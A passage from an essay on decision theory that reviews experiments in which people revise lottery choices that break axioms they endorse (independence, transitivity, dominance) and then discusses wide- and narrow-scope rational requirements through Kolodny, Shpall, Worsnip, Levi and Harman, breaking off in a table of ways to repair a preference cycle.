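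They then made 33 lottery choices, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had modelled on earlier experiments that produced many violations. Two of the questions together tested independence. The first offered $10 for certain or an 80% chance of $13.50, and the second offered a 25% chance of $10 or a 20% chance of $13.50. Each option in the second question is a 25% chance of getting the matching option in the first (0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20) and a 75% chance of nothing, so independence requires the same answer to both. Someone who takes the certain $10 and then the 20% chance of $13.50 violates independence, much as Savage did.

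In the last stage, each subject saw every case in which her choices conflicted with a rule she had selected. The rule and the choices appeared side by side, with a neutral note on what the rule would have picked instead. She could change her lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything alone. Of the 37 people who had selected independence and violated it on the two questions above, 11 changed their lottery choices to fit the rule, 4 dropped the rule and 21 left both as they were, according to the online appendix of Nielsen and Rehbeck. (The remaining person changed something but was still inconsistent.)

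### How often they repaired the choice

Selecting a rule did not help people to follow it. Subjects violated rules they had selected 30% of the time and rules they had not selected 24% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. Two later experiments with the same basic design had similar results. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports violations in 41% of cases where the person had endorsed the rule and 39% where they had not. In *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), the figures are 18% and 19%. If a commitment has to make people more likely to fulfil it, as Olsson held, then these people's commitments were empty, judged by their first choices. Any influence the rules had must have come later, when people saw the conflict.

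The table gives the results of that stage for Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory subjects. The rows do not quite add up to 100%, mainly because a few people changed their choices but remained inconsistent, or changed both their choices and the rule.

| Rule | Selected by | Violations by those who selected it | Changed the lottery choice | Dropped the rule | Left both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
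| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| **All six** | about 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| **Control axioms** | 11% | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, they kept the rule and changed their choices almost four times out of five. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards, but they do not claim this of violations in general.

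The totals depend heavily on dominance, which accounts for 194 of the 468 violations. Without those, people changed their lottery choices in 59% of cases and dropped the rule in about 7%. The dominance questions were unusually tricky. In one of them, lottery A gave a 10% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $9 and an 85% chance of $9.75. Lottery B gave a 5% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $1.50 and a 90% chance of $9.75. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given amount, but 59 people who had selected the dominance rule chose A, and 27 of them kept both the rule and their choice after seeing the conflict. Some of those 27 probably hadn't understood the explanation, since it is hard to believe that they had all thought about it and wanted the worse lottery.

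Of the 41 transitivity violations, 32 came from a list on which people chose between one risky lottery and a series of sure amounts, rising from $14 to $16.50 in steps of 50 cents. Someone who chooses $14.50 over the lottery, but the lottery over $15, has cyclic preferences if she prefers more money to less. In 22 of the 32 cases, people changed their choices to remove the cycle. People readily recognise this kind of cycle as a slip, which may help explain the high rate of repair for transitivity. The candidate with the three contracts, whose cycle is not a slip, may find it much harder to give up a preference.

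Some people might alter their choices to suit any rule they had selected, sensible or not. The fair test is therefore whether they repair violations of a real rule more often than violations of its opposite. In the pooled data they do. Bayle and colleagues repeated the comparison for each rule separately, and gave everyone equal weight, because the original analysis counted a person with many violations many times over. They found a clear difference only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. (With the original method, branch independence passes as well.)

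The evidence that people revise their choices to fit a rule they accept is particularly weak for independence, the axiom Savage and Allais argued about. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a further online experiment with 500 people that tested only this axiom. Participants who had selected independence changed their lottery choices to fit it in 31% of violations. Those who had selected its opposite changed their choices to fit that rule at the same rate.

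The lack of a difference for consistency may be due to too little data, since only seven violations of its opposite were available for comparison. The 79% repair rate for consistency may well be a real effect, and Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample is needed. They did collect a new online sample of 451 people for the independence of irrelevant alternatives. On average, these people repaired 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. The difference held up, but the laboratory subjects had repaired 71% by the same measure. Half of the online sample had also selected the opposite rule, which suggests that many of them weren't reading very closely.

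Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations of why people repair some violations and not others. The first is that independence, branch independence and dominance were all presented with complex diagrams of mixed lotteries, so people may fail to see that they have broken such a rule even when someone points it out. The second is that people see that they have violated independence and reject the axiom. The two explanations can't both be true of the same person, since someone who hasn't understood the conflict hasn't rejected the axiom, but the data do not distinguish between them.

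### Hearing the case for the violation

Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects saw rules without any argument for breaking them, whereas Savage had heard Allais's case before he decided against it. In 2024 Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse published an experiment that included such an argument. They updated Slovic and Tversky's method, using 147 subjects and real payments. Subjects chose between gambles like Allais's, displayed as tickets numbered from 1 to 100, much as in Savage's table. Those whose choices violated the sure-thing principle then read an argument for obeying it, while those whose choices obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. Everyone then chose again.

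Before the arguments, 60 people (41%) violated the principle, and afterwards 61 did. The total barely changed because 32 of the original violators now complied, while 33 people who had complied now violated the principle. At first, the violations were split about evenly between the pattern Allais defended and the opposite one. After the arguments, 50 of the 61 violations followed the pattern Allais defended.

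Savage's argument persuaded 53% of its readers to comply, while Allais's persuaded 36% of its readers to adopt his pattern. The difference doesn't clearly favour Savage, because half of the 32 people his argument persuaded had started with the opposite pattern to Allais's, which hardly anyone defends. Nobody in the experiment read a defence of that opposite pattern, so these people had little reason to keep it. Herweg and colleagues report that a 2025 follow-up by the same two researchers again found that people often maintained their violations.

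An experimenter can also suggest a reason for violating a rule by the way the lotteries appear on the screen. Herweg and colleagues included this choice, in which one random draw settles the result of both lotteries:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and Lottery 2 only 38%, so Lottery 1 dominates Lottery 2. But on some draws Lottery 1 pays nothing and Lottery 2 pays €30. A person who dreads the regret of missing that €30 may choose Lottery 2 even though she knows that Lottery 1 dominates it.

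In the groups that could see which prizes went together, 52% violated dominance at least once. A separate group of 112 people saw the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and chances, as in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, and none of them did. Decision theorists disagree about whether avoiding regret is a rational aim. But a person with that aim can explain her choice, which the subjects who were misled by the tricky dominance question probably could not.

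### Who counts as having accepted the rule?

Herweg and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design in several other ways. They left out the control axioms because they thought a sensible rule looks even better next to an absurd one. They called the rules "choice assistants" instead of decision rules. In the revision stage, people reviewed all their choices relating to a rule together, including those that complied with it, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck had presented each violation separately.

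Endorsement was lower than in the earlier experiment and varied much more from rule to rule. Of the 237 main subjects, 83% endorsed dominance, 68% transitivity, 54% consistency and 40% branch independence. Most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects may have accepted branch independence because it was presented alongside its opposite, or because they were given no reason to reject it.

Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and obeying it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About a quarter of the 948 cases (237 people times four rules) clearly fit one of these definitions, and almost 70% of those were intentional. This seems to directly contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck.

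Most of the intentional violators, however, had never accepted the rule. The published percentages imply about 167 intentional violations and 73 mistakes. The person had endorsed the rule at the start and then given it up in only about 49 of the intentional violations, but had endorsed it from the start in about 71 of the mistakes. So among people who accepted a rule and then found that they had broken it, about 60% of the clear cases were mistakes.

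Herweg and colleagues make a similar comparison for each rule. Among people who initially endorsed the rule, mistakes significantly outnumbered intentional violations for dominance. For transitivity and consistency, just under half of the clear cases were intentional. For branch independence, 62.5% were intentional, but there were too few cases to be confident that this wasn't due to chance.

Humphrey and Kruse objected to Nielsen and Rehbeck's decision to study revision only among people who had endorsed a rule. The objection is strong if we want to know whether an axiom is a good standard for people in general, because this method excludes many of those who reject it. But the restriction is appropriate for a question about people who accept the rule. Like Savage's imaginary critic, someone who never accepted branch independence may be right or wrong about it, but her choices don't conflict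 with anything she accepts.

That explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Even among people who endorsed the rules, Herweg and colleagues found more deliberate violation than Nielsen and Rehbeck did. The choice of rules must matter, since Herweg and colleagues did not test the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule for which there is the best evidence that people repair their violations. The way the lotteries were displayed seems to matter less than one might expect. In the group that saw plain lists, between 71% and 87% of the clear violations of transitivity, consistency and branch independence were still intentional. No one has yet varied the other features one at a time, so it is unclear how much the control axioms, the wording or the joint review of choices contributed.

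### Why do people leave an inconsistency standing?

Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects kept both the rule and the choices that broke it in 37% of violations, though they could have removed the conflict with a few clicks. Herweg and colleagues count such cases as neither mistakes nor intentional violations. Some subjects may have been tired. They left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time a given rule came up for revision and 40% the last time. That difference could be chance, but in another version of the experiment, where people paid $1 to make a choice themselves instead of using a rule, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

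Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) have better evidence in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, because they asked people for their reasons. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices between safe and risky investments that would determine how much the students could spend each year in retirement. The same choice came up in several forms. For example, a risky plan might appear once as a chain of 50-50 chances and once as a list of final amounts with their overall probabilities. Expected utility theory requires the same answer each time.

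The students did not endorse any rules in advance. When two of their answers conflicted, they saw both and said whether it made sense for the answers to differ. If their choices formed a cycle, they could rank the options or decline to. Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistencies between forms fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

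When the students reviewed pairs of their answers, they changed 46% of the pairs that conflicted but only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed, so they were not just changing whatever the experimenters asked about. Before choosing, they had read about a game-show winner who prefers the first of three prizes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. More than half said they could imagine having a cycle of preferences like this about some choices. Even so, the students removed 73% of the cycles in their own choices when they had the opportunity.

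One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Some students chose differently at a later stage depending on whether they had turned down a safe investment to get there. This happened in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues think a fair number of people may, on reflection, want to choose this way.

Students who kept inconsistent answers mostly gave one of two explanations. In 57% of cases they said the situations were different enough for them to want different choices, which amounts to denying that the rule applies. In 25% of cases they said some of the options were equally good to them. If so, there may be no violation. An agent who is indifferent between A and B can choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday without breaking any axiom, but an experiment that makes her pick one each time will record a reversal. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment could not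 detect indifference either, and they had picked their consistency questions because people in an earlier experiment were close to indifferent between the lotteries.

When students declined to rank the options in a cycle, 46% of the time they said that they didn't know which they preferred, and only 15% of the time that they found them equally good. Some of these students may have had incomplete preferences, and the experiment had forced them to choose as if they had a ranking.

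People may also accept a rule as generally sound but allow themselves exceptions. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler that someone can like a rule and also dislike what it recommends in a particular case, and needn't abandon either in general. People often treat rules of thumb this way, but the attitude fits the axioms less well, because someone who follows independence except when certainty is at stake has accepted something weaker than expected utility theory.

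People also gave mixed reasons for *removing* an inconsistency. In 46% of cases, the students in Benjamin and colleagues' study said they had changed an answer because their first choice was a mistake. In another 38%, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Only the first reason describes anything like the error Savage thought he had corrected, since students who gave the second may have had good preferences that the experiment altered.

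One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects said that the lotteries on which they had broken the rule "were the ones that troubled me most to choose". This person switched all of them to follow the rule, apparently using it to settle hard choices. Something similar may explain a surprising result from the online experiment. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their lottery choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped independence (36% against 17%), while people with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%). If thinking harder were enough to make people accept independence, we would expect the better scorers to side with it more often.

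Repairs also partly wear off. Benjamin and colleagues' students had fewer inconsistencies at the start of the second session than at the start of the first, but more than at the end of the first. Savage, similarly, still felt drawn to his old preference. But the students' final answers in the two sessions agreed with each other slightly more often than their initial answers had, 72% of the time compared with 68%. This is modest evidence that they were working towards settled preferences and not just removing inconsistencies.

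### From a wish to revise to an obligation

Thirty-two of Humphrey and Kruse's subjects stopped violating the sure-thing principle after reading Savage's argument, and thirty-three who had obeyed it started violating it after reading Allais's. If they changed their choices because they wished to, Gilboa's test implies that the first choices of both groups were irrational for them. But the two groups would probably have reached the opposite verdicts if they had read different analyses, and someone who read both arguments in turn might want to change her mind twice. The test shows how a person responds to a particular analysis. To conclude what she ought to prefer, we would need a reason to trust one analysis over the other, and the number of people each one persuaded is not such a reason.

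The test is also awkward for people who leave an inconsistency unresolved. Someone may understand that her choices violate independence, still want the rule to govern them, and not wish to change anything. By Gilboa's definition her behaviour is rational for her, even though it breaks a rule she accepts. Anyone who thinks she ought to resolve the inconsistency must believe that she ought to do so whether or not she wishes to.

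A strong wish to revise a choice doesn't establish an obligation to revise it. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that 46% of their subjects were willing to give up $1 for the chance to reconsider their choices under at least one rule. Those subjects cared about getting their choices right, or at least consistent. But people may pay to fix things they have no duty to fix or put off things they are obliged to do. Even if every subject had repaired every violation, or none had, that wouldn't show whether they were required to.

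The experiments are more useful for finding out which rules people accept. Savage thought a person must test a rule against hard cases, and someone who has endorsed independence only in the abstract, with coloured circles for lotteries, has not yet done that. When she sees what the rule implies for choices she cares about, she may find that she doesn't accept it after all. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who had selected independence dropped it in 24% of violations, after which their choices no longer conflicted with a rule they accepted.

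The difficult cases are people like the 21 laboratory subjects who kept both the independence rule and their answers to the questions about $10 and $13.50. Some were probably tired or confused. But suppose one of them understood the conflict, still accepted the rule, and didn't want to change either the rule or her answers. Any obligation she had to revise would come from her acceptance of the rule, not from a desire to revise.

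## Does accepting a standard create an obligation to revise the preference?

Someone can understand that her preferences break a rule she accepts and have no wish to change anything. If she ought to revise them anyway, some argument should lead from her acceptance of the rule to that conclusion. The candidate with the three contracts is a good person to test it on, because transitivity is a simple standard and her violation is plain. The argument might go like this:

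1. The candidate accepts transitivity as the standard for her preferences.
2. She sees that A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A violate it.
3. If she accepts a standard, rationality requires her preferences to conform to it.
4. So rationality requires her preferences to be transitive (from 1 and 3).
5. Her preferences can be transitive only if she changes at least one of them.
6. So rationality requires her to change at least one of them (from 4 and 5).
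7. She ought to do what rationality requires of her.
8. So she ought to change at least one of her preferences.

The conclusion does not say which preference she ought to change.

Step 1 best supports the argument if accepting transitivity means believing that her preferences ought to be transitive, or intending to make them so. A disposition to correct departures from transitivity does not support step 3. If the purchasing manager who usually re-ranks his suppliers leaves a cycle uncorrected one day, he breaks a habit without going against anything he believes or intends.

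Step 2 contributes little to the argument. Step 5 is true because her preferences violate transitivity, whether or not she notices, so the argument would apply equally to someone who had never noticed her cycle. If noticing matters, nothing in the argument explains why. Steps 3 and 7 have more serious problems.

### Four ways out of the cycle

Step 3 is ambiguous between two requirements:

- **Narrow scope:** if she accepts transitivity, then rationality requires her preferences to be transitive.
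- **Wide scope:** rationality requires that, if she accepts transitivity, her preferences are transitive.

Suppose the law requires you to insure any car you own. An owner without insurance can comply by buying some or by selling the car. A wide-scope requirement similarly forbids a combination of attitudes, and a person can meet it by changing any one of them. The candidate has four attitudes in the forbidden combination, and so has four ways to meet the requirement.

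| What she changes | Her ranking afterwards | Does she still accept transitivity? |
|---|---|---|
| reverses A ≻ B | B ≻ C ≻ A | yes |
| reverses B ≻ C | C ≻ A ≻ B | yes |
| reverses C ≻ A | A ≻ B ≻ C | yes |
| stops accepting transitivity | the same cycle | no |

(Weakening a single preference to indifference would not be enough. If she keeps B ≻ C and C ≻ A, for example, transitivity demands B ≻ A.)

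All four changes satisfy the wide-scope requirement, including the last, which leaves every preference as it was. So step 4 follows if step 3 has narrow scope, but not if it has wide scope.

Giving up the standard would not help the candidate if transitivity were a requirement of rationality that binds even people who reject it. In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz thinks that transitivity has a strong claim to being such a requirement, and that Isaac Levi largely agrees with him. If they are right, she has to revise a preference, but not because she accepts transitivity. Acceptance matters more in a case like Savage's, because there is much less agreement that independence binds everyone.

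### Is giving up the standard too easy?

Philosophers usually argue about scope using the *enkratic requirement*, which connects believing that you ought to do something with intending to do it. Haq (2016), in *Attitudinal Commitments and the Scope of Rational Requirements*, gives the example of Alex, who believes that he ought to have salad for lunch every day. At a restaurant, he can't bring himself to order it and has steak instead. Unknown to him, the salad was contaminated, so the steak was the better choice, but he still seems to have made some kind of mistake.

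On the wide-scope view, Alex's fault is that his attitudes don't fit together, and he could fix this by ceasing to believe that he should eat salad. Haq finds this charge too weak. She argues that someone who has thought carefully about what to do, is confident of the answer and then fails to follow through is being evasive, and that the narrow-scope requirement captures this. The same complaint applies to someone who studies transitivity, becomes convinced of it, and abandons it as soon as she discovers that her own preferences are cyclic.

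The complaint has some force, but a defender of narrow scope has to be careful about where to apply it. Suppose we read transitivity itself as a set of narrow-scope requirements, so that having two of the preferences makes a third one obligatory. Then the candidate faces three demands:

- from A ≻ B and B ≻ C, she must have A ≻ C;
- from B ≻ C and C ≻ A, she must have B ≻ A;
- from C ≻ A and A ≻ B, she must have C ≻ B.

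If she obeys all three demands, she ends up with A ≻ C, C ≻ B and B ≻ A, which is the original cycle reversed. Obeying them again returns her to the original cycle. A requirement that she can obey perfectly without ever becoming transitive is not a sensible reading of the axiom. The narrow-scope view is more plausible as an account of the link between *accepting* transitivity and having transitive preferences. That version implies step 4, but it still doesn't favour any of the first three rows of the table over the others.

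### States and processes

In *State or process requirements?*, Niko Kolodny (2007) argues that the dispute over scope is unproductive if the requirements govern states, meaning the attitudes a person has at a given time. On both readings, the only state that violates the requirement is accepting transitivity while having intransitive preferences. The readings differ only in how they describe the candidate if she stops accepting transitivity. On the wide-scope reading she satisfies the requirement, while on the narrow-scope reading it no longer applies to her, so she doesn't violate it.

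Kolodny thinks scope matters for process requirements, which concern "how, going forward, one is to form, retain or revise one's attitudes". A narrow-scope process requirement might be that once the candidate's belief in transitivity conflicts with her preferences, she must resolve the conflict by revising the preferences. She would then violate the requirement by dropping the belief instead, even though that would leave her coherent.

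A process requirement fits the question better than a requirement on states, because whether she ought to revise is a question about what to do next. But Julian Fink, who quotes Kolodny's definition, doubts that the need for rationality to guide us is enough to show that process requirements exist. He also sees a tension between the definition and Kolodny's examples.

Kolodny's earlier paper *Why Be Rational?* (2005) proposes a test for whether a process requirement has narrow scope. The requirement has wide scope only if the person can reason from either of the conflicting attitudes to revising the other. Alex can reason from "I ought to have salad" to an intention to order it. He can't reason from lacking that intention to dropping the belief, because the lack of an intention gives him no premise. By this test, the enkratic requirement has narrow scope.

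The candidate's case comes out differently if a preference is a judgement that one option is more desirable than another. She can reason from transitivity to the conclusion that one of her judgements must go. But she can also reason that A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A, and conclude that transitivity is not a requirement after all. Savage expected people to test his axioms in much this way. The second piece of reasoning may be bad, since it is only as good as the three judgements, but it is not the absurd move that Alex would be making. By Kolodny's own test, then, the requirement linking an axiom to the preferences that break it looks wide. (The test assumes that reasoning can end in giving up an attitude, which Broome's model does not allow in either direction.)

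### The symmetry objection and Shpall's answer

Under a wide-scope requirement, all ways of resolving a conflict are equally acceptable. Kolodny and Mark Schroeder object that they should not be. In *Wide and narrow scope*, Sam Shpall (2011) distinguishes a bad version of this objection from a good one.

One bad objection to a wide-scope requirement is that it must be false because it permits a person to drop a belief merely because she isn't living up to it. Shpall replies that people often drop such a belief for a better reason, such as reconsidering the evidence. If someone drops it only because it is inconvenient, she satisfies the enkratic requirement but probably violates another, such as a requirement to believe only on the basis of evidence.

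The good version of the objection is that the wide-scope requirement is true but incomplete. In Shpall's example, Bob and Bill each believe that they ought to ask Jenny on a date. Bill has good grounds for this belief. Bob has none, because Jenny has shown him only scorn and he is in no condition to be turned down. If both men come to intend to ask her, both are rational in one respect, since they intend what they believe they ought to do. If both give up the belief, only Bob does anything rational. Following such a belief is therefore always rational in some respect, while abandoning it is only sometimes so.

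Shpall explains the difference by distinguishing rational *requirements* from rational *commitments*. A requirement has wide scope and is decisive, in that it determines what is rational once everything relevant is considered. A commitment has narrow scope, so Bob's belief commits him to asking Jenny out even though, all things considered, he would do better to give up the belief.

In these terms, the candidate's belief in transitivity commits her to transitive preferences. If she reverses a preference because she believes in transitivity, she does something rational in at least one respect, whereas giving up transitivity is not rational in any respect unless she has further grounds for it. This difference answers the charge that dropping the standard is too easy. But if we replace step 4 with "she is committed to having transitive preferences", steps 6 and 8 no longer follow, because a commitment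 does not settle what she ought to do overall.

The candidate may have other commitments. If preferences generate commitments as beliefs do, then A ≻ B and B ≻ C commit her to A ≻ C, and each of the other pairs commits her to reversing a different preference. Her acceptance of transitivity counts against holding all three preferences together, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between these commitments.

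### When the standard is a foolish one

The main argument against narrow scope is that it lets ridiculous beliefs create requirements. Shpall imagines believing, on very poor evidence, that he ought to spit on Velázquez's painting *Las Meninas*. Under a narrow-scope enkratic requirement, rationality would require him to intend to spit on it. Shpall objects that requirements are not so easy to acquire. Any sensible person would advise him to give up the belief.

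In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, subjects sometimes selected the opposites of the real axioms, such as the rule that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose C over A. Suppose a subject sincerely accepts this rule but has the preferences A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ≻ C. If acceptance alone obliged her to conform, she would have to replace A ≻ C with C ≻ A, which would make her preferences cyclic. If transitivity is also a requirement of rationality in its own right, rationality would both require and forbid this change.

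The wide-scope view avoids this, because she can meet the requirement by giving up the silly rule. Laboratory subjects seem to have recognized the difference between the two kinds of rule. When their choices conflicted with one of the opposite rules, they dropped the rule more often than they changed their choices, but when their choices conflicted with one of the real rules, they more often changed their choices.

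The wide-scope reading doesn't fully solve the problem of foolish standards, because some people can't give theirs up. A man brought up to believe that he must never prefer a risky option to a safe one may be unable to stop believing it. If he prefers a risky option anyway, he can resolve the conflict only by changing that preference, which seems to imply that he ought to change it. A defender of wide scope can reply that his inability to give up the standard doesn't make conforming to it a good option. On this view, the man ought not to have this combination of attitudes but has no good way to get rid of it, and there is no contradiction in that, though it is unfortunate for him.

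Accepting a standard does not by itself oblige anyone to conform to it. Accepting a good standard might, but then the obligation seems to come from the standard's merits. Someone who has studied the independence axiom, considered Allais's gambles and still finds the axiom compelling has reasons to bring her preferences into line with it. Those reasons are whatever persuaded her, and her acceptance of the axiom does not strengthen them.

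### Is there any reason to be coherent?

Kolodny rejects step 7, which connects what rationality requires with what the candidate ought to do. He holds that some process requirements have narrow scope, but he avoids the absurd consequences by denying that there is any reason to comply with rational requirements as such. If there were, a person could create a reason to do something just by believing that she had one. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, and Shpall's example of the belief about the painting shows how implausible it would be.

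Kolodny then has to explain why incoherent people feel under pressure to change. In *Why Be Rational?* he suggested that the pressure comes from their beliefs about what they have reason to do. If the candidate believes that she has conclusive reason to have transitive preferences, it seems to her that she has such a reason, and when we tell her that she is being irrational we direct her attention to it. She really has that reason only if her belief is true, and in that case she had it before she accepted the standard.

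Other philosophers want to keep some connection between coherence and what people ought to do. In *Rationality Through Reasoning*, Broome believes that rationality gives us reasons, but admits that he cannot prove it. A common route to Kolodny's conclusion starts by treating reasons as "primitive", meaning that we can't explain them in terms of anything more basic. In *Are There Reasons to Be Rational?*, Olav Gjelsvik argues that someone who starts there should recognise that there are reasons to be rational.

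In *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), Benjamin Kiesewetter argues that being rational consists in responding correctly to the reasons available to you, and that there are no separate requirements of coherence. Incoherence still matters because it shows that the available reasons fail to support at least one of your conflicting attitudes, which you ought to give up. On this view, there would be a fact about which of the candidate's attitudes is at fault, but she can't tell from the incoherence alone which one it is. She might have to give up her belief in transitivity rather than revise her preferences.

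In *Fitting Things Together* (2021), Alex Worsnip argues that coherence is a distinct part of rationality and matters in its own right. He thinks that when a combination of attitudes is incoherent, a person has a reason to exclude it from the answers she might settle on when she deliberates. On this view, the candidate considering the contracts has a reason to rule out believing in transitivity while keeping all three preferences.

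Worsnip's proposal fits the cycle well. It excludes the combination from the options she considers in deliberation, without implying that her incoherence alone gives her a reason to reverse C ≻ A or to give up transitivity. It therefore avoids bootstrapping. But it supports a weaker conclusion than step 8, because the reason bears on how she deliberates, and she could comply with it by giving up the standard.

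Worsnip also holds that attitudes are incoherent, roughly, if part of having them is being disposed to give one up when you see clearly that you have them all. On this account, we would doubt that a subject really accepted independence if she clearly saw that she had violated it and felt no inclination to change anything. This is close to Olsson's point that a commitment is empty if it doesn't influence what a person does. Worsnip's account still allows for someone who accepts independence, feels the inclination to change, and resists it, as people do with other dispositions.

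### Levi on falling short of a commitment

Isaac Levi thought that people who fail to live up to their commitments are under a real but unusual obligation. In *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, Levi (1999) wrote that a person who falls short still has her commitments, in the sense that she has an obligation "to undertake steps to improve" her performance. He later described an inquirer as "under some obligation to fulfill the undertakings made when requested" and, if she can't, to look for ways to become able to.

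On this account, recognition does not create the obligation. The person in Olsson's example was committed to believing that Nancy is south of Helsinki before she realised it. Realising it did not change her commitments, but brought her closer to fulfilling them. The words "when requested" suggest that a commitment becomes pressing when something calls for it, such as a question she has to answer. For the candidate, the dean's request for a signature would be such an occasion.

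Levi was writing about belief. He added that the same approach applies to value judgements but did not develop the point there, so any application to preferences is partly guesswork.

Levi's theory sets a very high standard, and the obligation to meet it is correspondingly mild. In *Rationality and commitment* (2012), an essay from his 1997 book *The Covenant of Reason*, he denied that rational agents have to obey the principles of rationality "to the letter", which nobody can do. He compared beliefs and value judgements to religious vows, which often impose obligations that only an angel could fulfil.

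In *The mind we do not change*, Wolfram Hinzen reports Levi's argument against lowering the standard to something people can manage. However much we weaken the principles, some situations will be too complex or stressful for people to follow them, so we would have to keep weakening them until nothing of interest was left. Hinzen compares an unmet ideal to a broken promise, which is still a promise, and agrees that failing to meet an ideal is no reason to abandon it as long as there are ways to get closer.

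Hinzen also explains Levi's distinction between therapy and inquiry. A person needs therapy, which here includes training and mechanical aids, when she isn't fulfilling her commitments, and inquiry when she has to justify changing them. Savage's ticket table could count as a therapeutic aid, since it helped him see what his axioms implied for Allais's gambles. The candidate's case is harder to classify. If she is tired and has lost track of her comparisons, she may only need to write them down. But if she holds each of her three preferences after reflection, her commitments themselves conflict, and therapy won't help until she has decided which of them to give up.

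According to Hinzen, Levi treated the principles of rationality as immune from revision, because he thought that without fixed principles there could be no general theory of how to justify a change of mind. If transitivity is one of those principles, then on Levi's view she cannot take the option in the last row of the table.

### What noticing changes

Levi's account implies that the candidate's commitments were the same before and after she noticed her cycle. But noticing it affects what she can do about it, and according to a widely held principle, a person ought to do something only if she is able to ("ought" implies "can"). Nobody can check every triple of options for a loop, so the claim that a person ought never to have a cycle is too strong. Before the candidate noticed hers, she could have changed one of the preferences by chance, but she could not have set out to repair a fault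 she didn't know about. An obligation to repair the cycle therefore begins when she recognizes it, at the earliest, even if the commitment behind the obligation is older, which is what step 2 should have established.

Even after she notices the incoherence, she may not be able to change her preferences at will. She may know that she would be more coherent without C ≻ A and still find that C looks better every time she compares the two contracts. Savage found his cyclic preferences easy to reverse, but his original reaction to Allais's percentages never quite left him. If she can't drop a preference at will, she isn't obliged to drop it at will. She can still do things that might shift it, such as writing out what the extra thousand dollars would buy, or talking to someone who has held both posts. Levi's obligation to take steps towards improvement is therefore compatible with "ought implies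 can", unlike an obligation to be coherent at once.

She also needs to know how soon to act. In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman argued that someone who discovers an inconsistency in her beliefs need not always remove it straight away. She may not have time to work out what to revise, or every revision she can think of may be worse than keeping the inconsistency. It can then be reasonable to keep the inconsistent beliefs and avoid drawing conclusions that exploit the inconsistency. One of his examples is the liar paradox, in which ordinary assumptions about truth lead to a contradiction when applied to the sentence "This sentence is not true". Most people who learn of this have no idea how to fix their assumptions, and they sensibly keep using them for other sentences.

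In Levi's theory, an inconsistency among beliefs can be more serious than Harman's advice suggests. A person's full beliefs determine what she regards as possible, and inconsistent beliefs cannot do this. Olsson objected that she would have no rational way to escape the inconsistency, since she would have to rely on the same useless beliefs to decide what to give up. Levi revised his theory in response and held that people escape inconsistency by routine, not by deliberation.

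A cycle of preferences is usually less disabling. The candidate has no best contract among A, B and C, but she can still prefer all three to unemployment, and her opinions about where to live are unaffected. She can therefore think about her cycle without relying on the part of her ranking that has gone wrong. This makes Harman's case for delay stronger for preferences than for belief, provided that nobody is asking her to choose among those three contracts. (How she should choose if somebody is asking is a separate problem.)

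Revising in haste is also risky, because she could reverse the first preference that came to mind and lose one she had good reason to keep. Some students in Benjamin and colleagues' study changed their answers because the questions had altered what they wanted. If she first thinks about rank and pay, she is more likely to end up with preferences she endorses.

While she waits, she still violates transitivity. If rationality requires coherence at every moment, she is not fully rational during that time, yet she may be doing nothing that she ought not to do. Step 7 is therefore too strong as a claim about what she ought to do *now*. A more defensible version is that, once she knows about the conflict, she ought to treat it as unresolved and work on it as its importance and her abilities allow.

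A person who is waiting in this sense says "I don't yet know which of these to change," and Harman's argument allows her to leave the question open. A person who says "I accept the rule, I see that my preferences break it, and I am content with both" has instead decided to keep everything, which is the one combination that Worsnip thinks she has a reason to exclude. The 21 laboratory subjects who kept both the independence rule and their answers about $10 and $13.50 may have included both kinds of people, but the experiment recorded them all the same way.

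## Which preference should change, or should the standard be given up?

Suppose the candidate with the three contracts now tries to repair her preferences. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and she still accepts transitivity. If she wants a strict ranking of the contracts, she has six to choose from.

| Ranking | Preferences she reverses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C | C ≻ A | 1 |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | A ≻ B | 1 |
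| C ≻ A ≻ B | B ≻ C | 1 |
| A ≻ C ≻ B | B ≻ C and C ≻ A | 2 |
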